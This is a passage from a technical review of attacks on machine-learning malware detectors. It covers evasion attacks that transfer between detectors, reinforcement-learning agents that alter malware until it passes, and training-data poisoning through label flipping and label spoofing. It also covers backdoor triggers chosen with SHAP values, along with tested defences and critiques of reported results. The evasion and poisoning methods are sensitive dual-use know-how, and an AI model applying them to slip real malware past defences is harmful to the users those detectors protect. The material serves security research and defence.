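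The attack transfers because the same changes lower both models' scores. Models trained on similar data also tend to learn the same shortcuts, because their data contain the same accidental patterns from how they were collected. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Demontis and colleagues that attributes successful transfer to similarities between models' gradients and decision boundaries.

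Transfer fails when the attacker stops changing the malware too early. If the surrogate had given familiar text a weight of −2.1, the malware's score would have dropped to −0.1 after one change, and the attacker might have submitted it then. The real detector would have scored it 0.5 and flagged it. Adding more than is needed to pass the surrogate guards against this, but every extra change could break the program or arouse suspicion.

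McFadden and colleagues measured in the laboratory how often attacks on one Android malware detector, the surrogate, also work on another, the target. When the two detectors differed only in their training files, 59.4% of attacks that targeted the surrogate also worked on the target. The figure was 44.7% with a different design, 42.5% with different features, and 41.3% when design, features and training year all differed. An attacker who knows very little about a detector can therefore expect a fair number of files to pass at the first attempt, but can't be sure that any particular file will.

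### From Anderson's agent to REPLICANT

With reinforcement learning, an attacker can learn to evade a detector from its verdicts alone. A program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually forms a policy, a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. Anderson and colleagues, several of them at the security company Endgame, applied this to Windows malware in a 2017 white paper and in their 2018 paper. Their agent chooses from a set of alterations meant to preserve a program's function, and repeatedly tests the altered malware against a detector that answers only "malicious" or "benign". The agent needs no information about the detector's features, and the finished policy can work on malware not used in training.

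The team acknowledged that the attack evaded detection much less often than better-informed attacks did. They also could not guarantee that every altered program still worked. To strengthen the detector, they retrained it on evasive ransomware, and a new attack then succeeded in 8% of cases instead of 12%.

Later teams kept the idea but changed the learning method. *MERLIN* (Quertier, Marais and colleagues, 2022) compared two learning algorithms. The better one raised evasion of an EMBER-trained detector from 67% to 74.2%, and of one commercial antivirus product from 30% to 70%. Evasion rates depend heavily on the data set, as Anderson and colleagues had already found, so these numbers don't measure how far the field had advanced since 2018.

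REPLICANT, from August 2026, is a much larger laboratory study, on Android. McFadden and colleagues trained seven types of detector on three feature sets (Drebin and two others) and in two training years, giving 42 combinations. They used each combination as both surrogate and target, for 1,764 pairings, and trained surrogates and targets on separate files. The attacker trains a policy against the surrogate and may then submit up to 20 versions of each malicious app to the target, which returns only a verdict.

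At every step, the policy either submits the app or adds a piece of benign code, which it chooses from a stock of 1,739 to 4,804 pieces, depending on the feature set. It earns a large reward for getting an app through and loses one point for each addition and each failed submission. On the toy detector, it would lose three points before the reward if it added the text, submitted, added the publisher details and submitted again. It loses only two if it adds both before submitting, so it learns to submit the file only after adding both.

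The policy therefore learns which additions tend to help a file with given features, and when a submission is worthwhile. Much of what it learns still applies when the detector changes. Averaged over all pairings of surrogate and target, the attack success rate, meaning the share of malware that passed within 20 submissions, was 78.8%, and an attempt used 7.4 submissions on average. The success rate was 96.6% when surrogate and target differed only in their training files, and 73.0% when they differed in design, features and year.

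Under the same conditions, the best earlier Android attack succeeded in 65.2% of cases, and the best of five earlier reinforcement-learning attacks, which the researchers had adapted from Windows, succeeded in about 73%. Files that the attacker had prepared in advance on the surrogate passed in 43.3% of cases, but this comparison favours the policy, which gets up to 20 attempts while a prepared file gets one. On average, the policy had a higher success rate within three attempts. A version that chose its additions and when to submit at random succeeded in 59.4% of cases, so most of REPLICANT's success comes from having thousands of pieces of benign code and 20 attempts, and the learned policy adds about 19 percentage points.

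It is less clear how well the 78.8% applies to working malware, because McFadden and colleagues ran the evaluation on lists of features, using effects they had computed in advance for each piece of code. The pieces come from earlier research, including the line of work by Pierazzi and colleagues. Scano and colleagues found broken apps and underestimated side effects in that line of work. If only 32 in 50 of REPLICANT's apps kept their behaviour, the rate would fall to about 50%. The real share could be higher or lower, and finding it would require building and running the apps.

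The data also make the attacker's job easier than it might be in practice. Surrogate and target were always trained on apps from the same collection of 224,965 Google Play apps, gathered and labelled in the same way, whereas a security company's private data could differ more from the attacker's. When the researchers required four antivirus votes instead of two to label an app malicious, the success rate rose to 94.1%, partly because the surrogates became better guides to the targets. One target, a detector that was itself trained by reinforcement learning, was much harder to evade than the average suggests. Only 41.1% of the malware got past it when the surrogate differed in design, features and year.

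### Using the attack to harden a detector

A defender can run the same attack against their own detector and retrain it on the files that evaded detection, labelled as malware. This is called adversarial training, which Anderson and colleagues attempted with ransomware. McFadden and colleagues repeated the cycle 15 times for each of the seven detectors, using Drebin features. In each round, they trained a new policy with full access to the detector's scores and collected every evasive variant it found during training. A fresh REPLICANT policy with the same access then succeeded in only 9.9% of cases, and the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues succeeded in 16.3%.

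Hardening with the older attack worked less well, leaving success rates of 35.6% for that attack and 62.4% for REPLICANT. The older attack always picks the addition that helps most at that moment, so it keeps reusing the same few, and the detector learns only about those. A policy that is still learning tries many different combinations, including ineffective ones, so the detector learns from a wider range of what an attacker might do.

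Hardening the detectors lowered their average $F_1$ score (a combined measure of how much malware they catch and how many of their alarms are correct) from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month after training. Over three years, the hardened detectors scored slightly higher than the originals, at 29.5 against 26.7, though both scores are poor.

A more serious weakness appears when the attacker has tools that the defender didn't train against. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using part of a stock of benign code, then gave the attacker progressively more of it. REPLICANT succeeded in 8.7% of cases when the attacker had the same code as the defender, and in 91.3% when the attacker had the full stock. The detectors had learned to resist little beyond particular additions, and a real defender can't know the attacker's full stock. Updating a hardened detector on ordinary new files also weakens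 it, unless the defender adds fresh evasive variants each time.

### Adding declarations to Windows programs

Dautartas and colleagues used a narrower kind of change, hiding malware by adding declarations of system functions. In their laboratory study of May 2026, they described 3,799 Windows programs only by the system functions each one declares. Of these, 678 were malware, and the rest were five kinds of benign software, including office tools and multimedia programs. The detector combined several models to assign each program to one of the six groups.

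The attack tries to make each malicious program look like one kind of benign software. A separate model, trained only on benign programs, first picks the kind that the malware already resembles most. A neural network then scores every function not already in the program's list by how much it would help the disguise. The attack adds the highest-scoring ones and never removes anything. The researchers compared this with adding the functions most common in the chosen kind of software, and with adding functions at random. The table gives the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

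| Functions added | Chosen by the network | Most common in the chosen kind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Adding functions at random has little effect, even with 50 additions, so a longer list alone doesn't fool the detector. The network does better than the list of common functions because it chooses different additions for each program. With 20 additions, 99% of the malware that passed was also placed in the intended group. But results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 additions, and each run tested only about 100 malicious programs.

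The attacker in this study also knows more than most. Dautartas and colleagues assume the attacker has the detector's feature set and similar training data, but not its internal weights. Yet they trained the attack using a smooth stand-in for the detector, built from the probabilities the detector assigned to every training file. A product that returns only verdicts would not supply these probabilities, and the team leaves open whether the attack works without them. The detector is also a weak substitute for a commercial one because it uses only declarations. The researchers report its accuracy across the six groups, but not how much malware it catches at a fixed false positive rate.

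They did test the attack on commercial engines. They added 50 functions to each of ten real malicious files and submitted the original and modified versions to VirusTotal. The average number of engines flagging a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3. The method is designed to preserve the programs' behaviour, but the paper reports no test in which the modified files ran. It also lacks a control for the effect of simply altering a known file, since any change can defeat an engine that recognises the file by its fingerprint. Scano and colleagues included such a control in their VirusTotal test on Android apps. Their attack cut the share of engines that flagged an app from 27% to 13%, but a new fingerprint alone, with the code unchanged, cut it to 22%. More than a third of the fall was therefore due to the new fingerprint rather than the changes meant to fool machine learning.

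After the change, at least 12 engines still flagged each of the ten Windows files. Anyone building a training set with the usual threshold of a few votes would therefore still label them all malicious. A customer has only one or two of those engines installed, so whether the malware gets through depends on which ones, and on whether the product also monitors what running programs do.

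## How can attackers corrupt the labels and samples a detector learns from?

A poisoning attack leaves the malware as it is and changes the detector, through its training data. Lan and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\tilde{D} \in \arg\max_{D}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{ts}, f^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f^\star \in \arg\min_{f}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D, f)$$

The part after "subject to" is the defender's ordinary training, which minimises the loss $L$ on a mixture of clean files $D_{tr}$ and the attacker's files $D$ to produce the detector $f^\star$. In the part before it, the attacker chooses $D$ to make that detector's error $\mathcal{L}$ on the test files $D_{ts}$ as large as possible. To do this, the attacker has to predict how each possible $D$ would change the trained detector. The defender doesn't know that the training data contains $D$.

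The effect of adding files to a detector's training data depends on the features those files have. The detector discussed earlier uses only one feature, whether a file has publisher details. It was trained on 1,000 benign files, of which 500 have them, and 1,000 malicious files, of which 269 do. It passes files with publisher details, because most of those in its training data are benign (500 to 269), and flags files without them, because most of those are malicious (731 to 500). If an attacker adds 232 files that are labeled malicious and lack publisher details, the retrained detector's verdicts don't change. If the 232 files have publisher details, malicious labels outnumber benign ones in that group too, by 501 to 500, so the retrained detector flags every file and its false positive rate rises from 50% to 100%.

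A real attacker can't compare every option this way, because testing each candidate set requires retraining the detector. Researchers instead either approximate the best set or poison at random.

Attackers can also aim at one file. They then replace the test set $D_{ts}$ with a single target $x_t$ and maximise $\mathcal{L}(x_t, f^\star)$. An attack on the whole detector shows up as soon as somebody measures its accuracy on clean files, but an attack on one file can leave that accuracy almost unchanged. (A backdoor lies in between, since it affects any file that carries a chosen pattern.)

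### Worms, spam and support vector machines

Poisoning predates today's machine-learning malware detectors. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked Polygraph, a system that collected suspicious network traffic and searched it for fragments common to all copies of a worm. Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the traffic was noise. In the simulated attack, each copy of the worm also sent a decoy, which shared random fragments with that copy but lacked the bytes every copy needed to break in. Polygraph tended to pair each copy with its own decoy and built signatures from the wrong fragments. One decoy per worm, or 50% noise, was enough to mislead it. A system's tolerance of accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance of deliberate ones.

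The 2008 attack on spam filters gave the attacker less freedom, because Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that the victim would correctly label every attack message as spam. They filled each message with a whole dictionary, and 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. The 1% share understates the size of the attack because the messages were so long. At 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together. A second attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target message still changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

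*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) came closer to solving the two-level problem itself. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and only the training points nearest the boundary determine where it runs. The researchers could therefore calculate how the boundary would shift if they moved one training point slightly. They moved the point step by step in whichever direction raised the error most, which finds a good position but not always the best one. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, one such point can considerably reduce the classifier's accuracy, but the attacker needs full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data.

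In label flipping, attackers change the labels of training samples but leave the samples themselves unchanged. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes work by Xiao and Eckert, who searched for the labels whose reversal would cause the most errors. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) pointed out that attackers can poison any classifier whose owner retrains it on data collected during use, which is how companies keep malware detectors current.

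*Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) reports the effect of randomly flipping labels in the training data of eight Windows malware detectors. The most accurate detector fell from 97.4% accuracy to 86.6% with 10% of the labels flipped, and to 82.2% with 20% flipped. The other results are harder to interpret because several detectors were inaccurate even before poisoning. One decision tree classified its training files almost perfectly but got only 59.7% of new files right. One neural network's accuracy rose by 11 percentage points after the first round of flips. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker is unlikely to have access to the training data in most situations.

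### Getting antivirus engines to attach the wrong label

Label spoofing avoids that obstacle because the attacker never has to tamper with the labels. Lan and colleagues described their version, AndroVenom, in a 2025 preprint and a March 2026 journal article. It exploits the signatures that antivirus engines still use. If a harmless Android app contains a small file that matches a known malware signature, many engines will flag the whole app, even though it never runs that file. The engines detect the file correctly, but anyone who uses their verdict as a training label will mark a harmless app as malware.

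The researchers put the known file in a part of the app that common feature sets don't cover. This changes the app's label but none of its features, so it has the same effect on training as flipping the label.

The researchers tried to unpack and rebuild 20,769 benign apps and succeeded without errors for 20,284. They then added a known malicious file to each rebuilt app and uploaded a random 160 to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, by an average of 13 of the 62 engines. As a control, the researchers uploaded all 20,284 rebuilt apps without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them, so the rebuilding can't explain the detections. A tool that combines the engines' names for malware families also assigned every altered app to the family of the file inside it, so an attacker can control the family label as well as whether the app is labeled malicious.

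This part of the study tests commercial products, and it is convincing. Thirteen votes are well above the usual thresholds, so only the few researchers who require votes from half of all engines would have kept these apps out of their malware sets. The test doesn't show how long the false labels would last. The researchers marked each upload as synthetic and then had VirusTotal delete all 160, so nobody could see whether later scans would have corrected the labels.

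A second test used antivirus products for phones on emulators without internet access, so that no samples could reach the vendors. Nine of 14 products worked offline, and at least one of them flagged each of the 19,067 altered apps that could be installed. The paper reports an average detection rate of 2%, but if at least one of nine products flagged every app, the average must be at least 11%. Either way, the phone products agreed with each other much less than the engines on VirusTotal did.

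Lan and colleagues stopped uploading at that point because more fake malware would have contaminated data sets that other people use. They simulated the rest of the attack in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, somebody has uploaded a batch of altered ransomware files to VirusTotal, so at least the uploading step has happened in practice.

### How false malicious labels help malware

A malware author can benefit from making harmless programs look malicious. If benign files start to score higher, the vendor has to raise the score above which the detector flags a file to keep false alarms rare, which lets more malware through.

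In the toy detector, the office administration tool has publisher details, so it scores 0 and passes. Malware with the same suspicious system calls but no publisher details scores 1, so the detector flags it. Suppose an attacker spoofs the labels of many harmless programs that have publisher details, until retraining moves that feature's weight from −1 to 0. The office tool then scores 1 and is flagged too. To stop flagging it, the vendor raises the cut-off to 1, which also lets the malware pass, even though its author hasn't changed it.

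In the simulation, Lan and colleagues used about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained on 80% of the full set. They relabelled randomly chosen benign training apps as malicious and left the test apps clean. Besides Drebin and MaMaDroid features, they used MalScan, which maps which functions in an app call each other and measures how central each function is. The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over ten runs.

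| Detector | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 48.1% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 78.1% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 14.7% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 53.0% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

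According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1% of the samples can disable various detectors, but the results in the table support this only weakly. At 1%, every detector except the neural network lost less than 4 percentage points, which is less than the results varied between runs. The neural network lost 11.6 points, which is also less than its standard deviation of 13.5. The cut-off is fragile too, because 0.1% of the roughly 4,150 benign test apps is about four apps, so a few unusual programs can move it.

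When 5% or more of the training set is poisoned, the damage to the linear detector and the neural network is too large to be explained by chance. Because the percentages refer to the whole training set, "20% poisoned" means that about 40% of the benign apps had false labels.

A vendor that accepts more false alarms loses much less detection to poisoning. At a false positive rate of 1%, the boosted trees caught 96.5% of malware without poisoning and 91.3% with 20% poisoning, while the linear detector fell from 92.4% to 57.3%. A vendor could also hold detection at 95% and let false alarms rise. At the highest level of poisoning, the linear detector's false positive rate then rose from 1.7% to 12.0%, or from about 17,000 to 120,000 false alarms on 999,000 benign files. The boosted trees' rate rose from 0.6% to 3.0%.

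The researchers repeated the attack on a small collection of 1,000 apps, where 1% of the training set is eight files. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the neural network's true positive rate fell from 66.8% to 46.4%, and those of the other two Drebin detectors fell by 5 to 6 points. These results deserve little weight because the test set held only about 100 benign apps, so a 0.1% false positive rate allows no false alarms, and the neural network's results had a standard deviation of over 25 points.

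The damage could be worse than the simulation suggests. Lan and colleagues state the two-level problem but don't solve it for this attack. Instead, they pick the poisoned apps at random, and an attacker who chose apps for their effect might need fewer. But the attacker's work would also benefit every other malware author whose files score just below the new cut-off.

### Framing a single app

The targeted version needs far fewer files. The attacker tries to get one legitimate program flagged, perhaps because a rival wants to damage its reputation or a government wants a pretext for blocking it. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok by adding slightly different copies of it, labeled malicious, to the training data, so that the detector would learn to classify anything that close to TikTok as malware.

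With five copies (0.015% of the training set) and a false positive rate of 1%, every detector flagged the genuine TikTok in all ten runs, except the neural network, which flagged it in eight. The share of other malware caught changed by about a percentage point, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

The result depends heavily on the cut-off. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, five copies had no effect on the linear detector or the boosted trees. An attack success rate of 80% against the boosted trees took 100 copies, and the linear detector never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000. A likely reason is that the linear detector, a support vector machine, stops adjusting to a training file once the file is a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary, and a strict cut-off may be further out than that. Against the two random forests, five copies still achieved success rates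 of 90% and 80%.

The experiment probably makes the attack look more effective than it is, for two reasons. The researchers created the copies only as lists of features, not as apps, so nobody has checked whether engines would flag real apps with those features. They also tested only one target. A company's training data would probably include many genuine versions of an app as popular as TikTok, all labelled benign, and each would make the detector more likely to classify the app correctly. A small developer with one version of one app wouldn't have this protection.

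### A filter for suspicious labels

Defenders can look for wrong labels by comparing each file with similar ones. Lan and colleagues tested one such method, Deep k-NN, which treats a file's label as an error if most of the $k$ most similar training files have a different label. This should catch a spoofed word processor if the files most similar to it are ordinary word processors.

The copies of TikTok don't stand out to the filter because each one's nearest neighbours are the other copies, which carry the same false label. With $k = 11$, a copy needs six neighbours with the same label for a majority, so seven copies could be enough to get past the filter. Five would be too few, since each would have only four other copies among its 11 neighbours. Lan and colleagues ran the filter against 100 copies, which leaves open whether it would have stopped their most striking result. Even if it had,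 an attacker could easily use seven copies instead of five.

The next table gives the results with 100 copies and $k = 11$, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last two columns measure how much the filter harms a defender who is not under attack.

| Detector | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Malware caught, no filter | Malware caught, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 0% | 0% | 57.0% | 60.8% |
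| Drebin, boosted trees | 80% | 0% | 88.2% | 72.6% |
| Drebin, neural network | 30% | 80% | 51.9% | 57.0% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 0% | 58.9% | 12.1% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 0% | 66.8% | 14.3% |

The filter stopped the attack on three detectors, but two of those then missed more than 85% of malware. One plausible reason is that real malware resembling benign software also looks mislabelled, so the filter removes the examples a detector needs to learn the hard cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter barely helped, and the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on every detector.

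Against random poisoning of 10% of the training set, the filter improved the linear detector and the neural network but made the boosted trees and both random forests worse. The boosted trees were the strongest detector in the study, so a vendor already using them would have weakened its detector by adding this defence.

Lan and colleagues suggest preventing the false labels in the first place. Adding a file to an app invalidates the developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could keep lists of properly signed legitimate apps and give altered copies no credit for their association with those apps. Detectors could also read the parts of an app that they now ignore. Spoofed apps would then have different features from ordinary ones, so their wrong labels would do less harm to the ordinary apps.

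### Malware that comes back with a benign label

The opposite mistake is to label malware as benign. This can happen without any attack on the labelling system, because malware altered to evade one detector may also evade the system that labels files for the next one.

In May 2026, Košťál and Jureček released a large collection of such files, described in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They ran five automatic attack tools, one of them in two configurations, on real Windows malware and kept at most one altered version of each original. This gave 44,347 files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type, for a total of 77,943.

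The headline evasion rate of 98.35% is for files sorted by family, and it includes only those that the target, a detector trained on the 2018 edition of EMBER, caught before they were altered. The detector missed 57.9% of the originals. Of the 18,750 it caught, 18,441 had altered versions that evaded it. For files sorted by type, the evasion rate was 92.20%.

The target was also weak by current standards. The EMBER2024 detector caught 97.6% of the same family-sorted originals, and the tools rarely evaded it. Most of ten leading antivirus products on VirusTotal also resisted the tools well. Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered files still worked, and acknowledge that such tools sometimes break programs.

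In the laboratory, they then simulated adding such files to a new detector's training data. They varied the altered files' share of the training set from 0.1% to 20%, and the mislabelled share of those files from none to all. With the family-sorted files, a detector trained on clean data missed 26.1% of altered malware. When 0.5% of the training set was altered files, all labelled benign, the detector missed 92.8%. Its $F_1$ score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases, so a standard test would have missed the problem.

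With correct labels, the same files improved the detector. In the family-sorted data, adding altered malware reduced evasion when at most 10% of the added files had the wrong label, and increased it when 20% or more did. In the type-sorted data, where the clean detector missed 72.9% of altered malware, adding the files still helped when 20% of their labels were wrong, and in some cases when 30% were.

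The toy detector roughly explains what share of labels must be wrong to outweigh the correct ones. For malware that scores 2, a wrong label pushes the score down with a force of 0.88 and a correct one pushes it up with a force of 0.12, so the two cancel when 12% of the labels are wrong. For malware that scores 1, the forces are 0.73 and 0.27, and they cancel at 27%. When a detector is less certain about the altered files, correct labels raise their scores more, so it takes more wrong labels to cancel them. The detectors in this experiment are built from decision trees and needn't follow this arithmetic closely, but the results go in the same direction.

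The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% is probably a worst case, because it requires the labelling system to miss every altered file. The usual threshold of a few votes would have caught all ten that Dautartas and colleagues sent to VirusTotal. With correct labels, files like those would have strengthened the detector. The danger is greater for files like those in EMBER2024's challenge set, which no engine detects at first.

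When Košťál and Jureček tested the detector from the family-sorted experiment on the type-sorted files, it caught only 27.5% of the malware, which suggests that it had mostly learned to recognise a few families. The test files also came from the same attack tools as the poisoned training files. The detector may have learned to associate the tools' traces with harmless software, in which case the poisoning might not have helped malware altered by other means.

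### How much public data do vendors use?

All of these attacks depend on the victim training on files from strangers and trusting the labels that come with them. Many academic researchers do this, and a detector trained that way has no defence against AndroVenom except a high vote threshold.

The case is weaker for commercial products, because vendors also train on files they have vetted themselves. Lan and colleagues' threat model doesn't assume that antivirus vendors retrain their main engines on public data sets or VirusTotal submissions. It covers anyone who uses the engines' combined votes as the true labels for a training set. How much the attack affects commercial detectors therefore depends on how many of a vendor's labels come from such votes, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

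That share matters most for attacks on the whole detector. Suppose a vendor trains on 50 million files and takes a fifth of them, with their labels, from a public feed. To poison 1% of the training set, an attacker would need 500,000 spoofed files, or one in twenty of the files from the feed. An upload campaign of that size would be hard to miss, and according to the simulation, it would do little damage to a detector built from boosted trees.

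An attack on a single app depends much less on how much public data the vendor uses. If the vendor takes one file in five from the feed at random, an attacker who wants five copies in the training set has to upload about 25. The attack fails if the vendor has its own trusted label for the target and checks new files against it. This is easy for an app like TikTok and much harder for a program the vendor has never seen.

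## How does a backdoor planted during training let later malware through?

A backdoor doesn't require mislabeled files, so unlike an attack on labels, it can work against a vendor who labels every file correctly. The attacker submits harmless files that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and waits for the vendor to train a detector on them. The detector then classifies malware carrying the trigger as harmless.

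### Counting the files that carry a pattern

Take 10,000 training files, half of them malicious, and a pattern so rare that only ten files carry it, five malicious and five benign. At this point the pattern tells the detector nothing. The attacker now adds 90 harmless files that carry it, which make up 0.9% of the new total. Of the 100 carriers, 95 are benign. If the pattern were the detector's only feature, training would move its weight from ln(5/5) = 0 to

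$$w = \ln\frac{5}{95} \approx -2.9$$

With that weight added to the toy detector, malware that scores 2 would drop to −0.9 and pass.

Every label in this example is correct. Antivirus engines find nothing wrong with the 90 files, and neither would an analyst, because the files are harmless. The backdoor is a shortcut that the attacker deliberately taught the detector, which is to treat files with the pattern as benign. This rule fits all the files the detector has seen. Only malware carrying the pattern could contradict it, and the attacker withholds that malware until training is over.

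The attack depends on the pattern being rare. If 5,000 of the original files carried it, half of them malicious, the same 90 additions would raise the benign share of files with the pattern only from 50% to 50.9%. Rarity also makes the backdoor hard to notice in an ordinary accuracy test. Among 10,000 new files from the same sources, about ten would carry the pattern by chance, so a detector that called all ten benign would miss about five malicious files.

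### Choosing a trigger with SHAP values

Severi and colleagues asked how an attacker could find a good pattern among thousands of features. They write the attacker's goal as two conditions on the backdoored detector $F_b$, where $F$ is the same detector trained on clean data:

$$F_b(x) = F(x), \qquad F_b(x_{\text{trigger}}) = \text{benign}$$

The attacker wants the detector to work normally on ordinary files but let through malware carrying the trigger. The attacker also wants to plant few files and change few features. All the attackers in the study know which features the detector uses, and even the strongest may only use feature values that occur in real benign files.

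To find the trigger, the researchers used SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory that divides a detector's score among its features:

$$\text{score}(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x)$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average score and $\phi_j(x)$ is how far feature $j$ moves this file's score from that average. A positive value pushes the score towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign". In the toy detector, publisher details have a weight of −1, and 38% of the files in the earlier example carry them. A file with publisher details therefore gets a SHAP value of −0.62 for that feature, and a file without them gets +0.38. SHAP also gives comparable numbers for decision trees and neural networks.

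Summing SHAP values over many files shows an attacker what to target. If the sum of a feature's absolute SHAP values is large, the feature strongly influences the detector's verdicts. If one particular value of that feature has SHAP values near zero, or rarely occurs, the training data contain little evidence about what it means, so a few planted files can determine what the detector learns about it.

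To build a strong trigger, an attacker chooses influential features separately and gives them values of this kind. But once the trigger includes three or four features, no genuine file in the data matches the combination.

To build an inconspicuous trigger, the attacker starts with the feature that most strongly indicates "benign" and picks a value for it that is common among benign files. The attacker then keeps only the files with that value and repeats the choice among them. Hundreds or thousands of genuine files still match such a trigger when it covers 32 features, so the planted files don't stand out. This also makes the attack weaker, because the model learns from all the other files that share the pattern as well as the planted ones.

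Severi and colleagues trained their detectors on 600,000 Windows programs from the first edition of EMBER, half of them malicious. With 6,000 planted files (1% of the training set) and a strong trigger of 8 features out of 2,351, a detector made of boosted decision trees caught only 2.8% of the trigger-carrying malware that the clean detector had caught. With 1,500 planted files, the backdoored detector still caught 30.9%. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

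The attack worked less well against a neural network, which still caught 36.8% of the malware when the attacker used a strong trigger of 16 features and 6,000 planted files. Doubling the number of planted files raised detection to 53.8%, which is not what one would expect from the counting example.

### The same attack with real programs

Those results depend on the attacker being able to set any feature to any value found in the data. Most EMBER features don't allow this because they come from feature hashing. A hash function assigns each item, such as a piece of text, to one of a fixed number of buckets, and the detector receives only the bucket totals. An attacker can't easily work backwards from a desired total to items that would produce it. Excluding the hashed features left 35, and also excluding features that affect one another left 17.

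The table shows how much triggered malware the boosted trees still caught with 1% poisoning. The last column gives the result of a defence, described below, that the researchers tested on the 17-feature attacks.

| Trigger | Detected, 8 of all 2,351 features | Detected, 17 usable features | Planted files the defence removed, of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.8% | 55.8% | 6,000 |
| Inconspicuous | 23.7% | 83.2% | 204 |

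An attacker who could alter only the 17 features and designed the trigger on a surrogate model did about as well as one with full access. Detection fell to 54.5% for the boosted trees and 56.8% for the neural network. A black-box attacker, who estimated SHAP values by querying the boosted trees, reduced detection to 44.6%. Severi and colleagues call the black-box attack slightly weaker than one with full access, but their table of defences lists 55.8% detection for full access, which would make the black-box attack stronger. The difference may just be variation between runs.

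The weakest attacker tested used a surrogate model, a fifth of the training data and an inconspicuous trigger. Detection fell by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and about 40 points at 4%.

The researchers also checked whether the modified programs still worked. They could apply the boosted-tree trigger to 75 of 100 benign programs, and a sandbox still judged all 75 benign. Of 100 malicious programs, 47 were still demonstrably malicious after modification. If 55% of those evade the detector, as in the black-box test, an attacker can get about a quarter of a collection of existing malware through. An attacker who writes new malware can get a larger share through by designing it to fit the trigger.

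The method also worked on other file types. A PDF detector caught 21.1% of malware containing the trigger when 1.5% of its training data was poisoned, and a linear Android detector caught 42.9% when 2% was poisoned.

The defence in the table is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a file as an outlier if only a few splits separate it from the rest. It removed every planted file with a strong trigger, along with about 11,500 of the 300,000 genuine benign files, and detection returned to 99.2%. This worked only after the researchers reduced the data to the 32 most important features. On the full feature set, it found about 1% of the planted files. Two other defences, one based on clustering and one on the main directions of variation in the data, never removed all the planted files, and each discarded at least 45,000 genuine ones.

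The attacker's trade-off between strength and stealth is clearest in the 17-feature results. The inconspicuous trigger survived the defence but let only 17% of the malware through, compared with 44% for the strong trigger, which the defender could find.

### Which harmless files to plant

The choice of files helps explain the neural network's odd response to additional planted files. In the toy detector, a word processor scores −3.5, well within the benign range, so its benign label pushes on the trigger's weight with a force of only 0.03. The office administration tool without publisher details scores 1, so its benign label pushes with a force of 0.73, about 25 times as hard.

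Suppose that, of the 100 carriers, the five malicious ones score 2 before the trigger's weight is added, the five original benign ones are word processors, and training changes only the trigger's weight. If the 90 planted files are also word processors, the trigger gets a weight of about −0.85. Malware that scored 2 then scores about 1.15, and the detector still flags it. If the 90 files are office tools, the weight is about −4, so the same malware scores about −2 and passes easily. The attacker plants the same number of files in both cases, all correctly labelled.

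Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, built an attack on this principle. They rank benign files by a p-value, the share of benign files that look at least as unlike the benign class as the file in question:

$$p(z) = \frac{\#\{j : \alpha_j \ge \alpha_z\}}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much a file differs from the benign class, as scored by a detector, and $n$ is the number of benign files. The attackers plant only files with a p-value below 0.01, the least benign-looking 1%. For the trigger, they choose features that have the same value in nearly all files and set them to values that almost no file has. Feature sets like EMBER's have many such rare values, because one feature can take tens of thousands of values while most files have one of only a few.

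An attacker with full access to a neural network trained on EMBER cut detection of triggered malware to 0.22% by planting 30 files with a four-feature trigger. These were 0.01% of the benign training files, or 0.005% of the whole training set. In a further test, planting a single well-chosen file cut detection to 0%. Planting more files with high p-values weakened the attack. This fits Severi and colleagues' result on their neural network, where the planted files were random.

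Android detectors built on Drebin features were somewhat harder to poison because each feature can only be yes or no. Ten planted apps and a 16-feature trigger cut a neural network's detection rate for malware carrying the trigger to 4.8%. With a four-feature trigger, the network still caught 53.4%.

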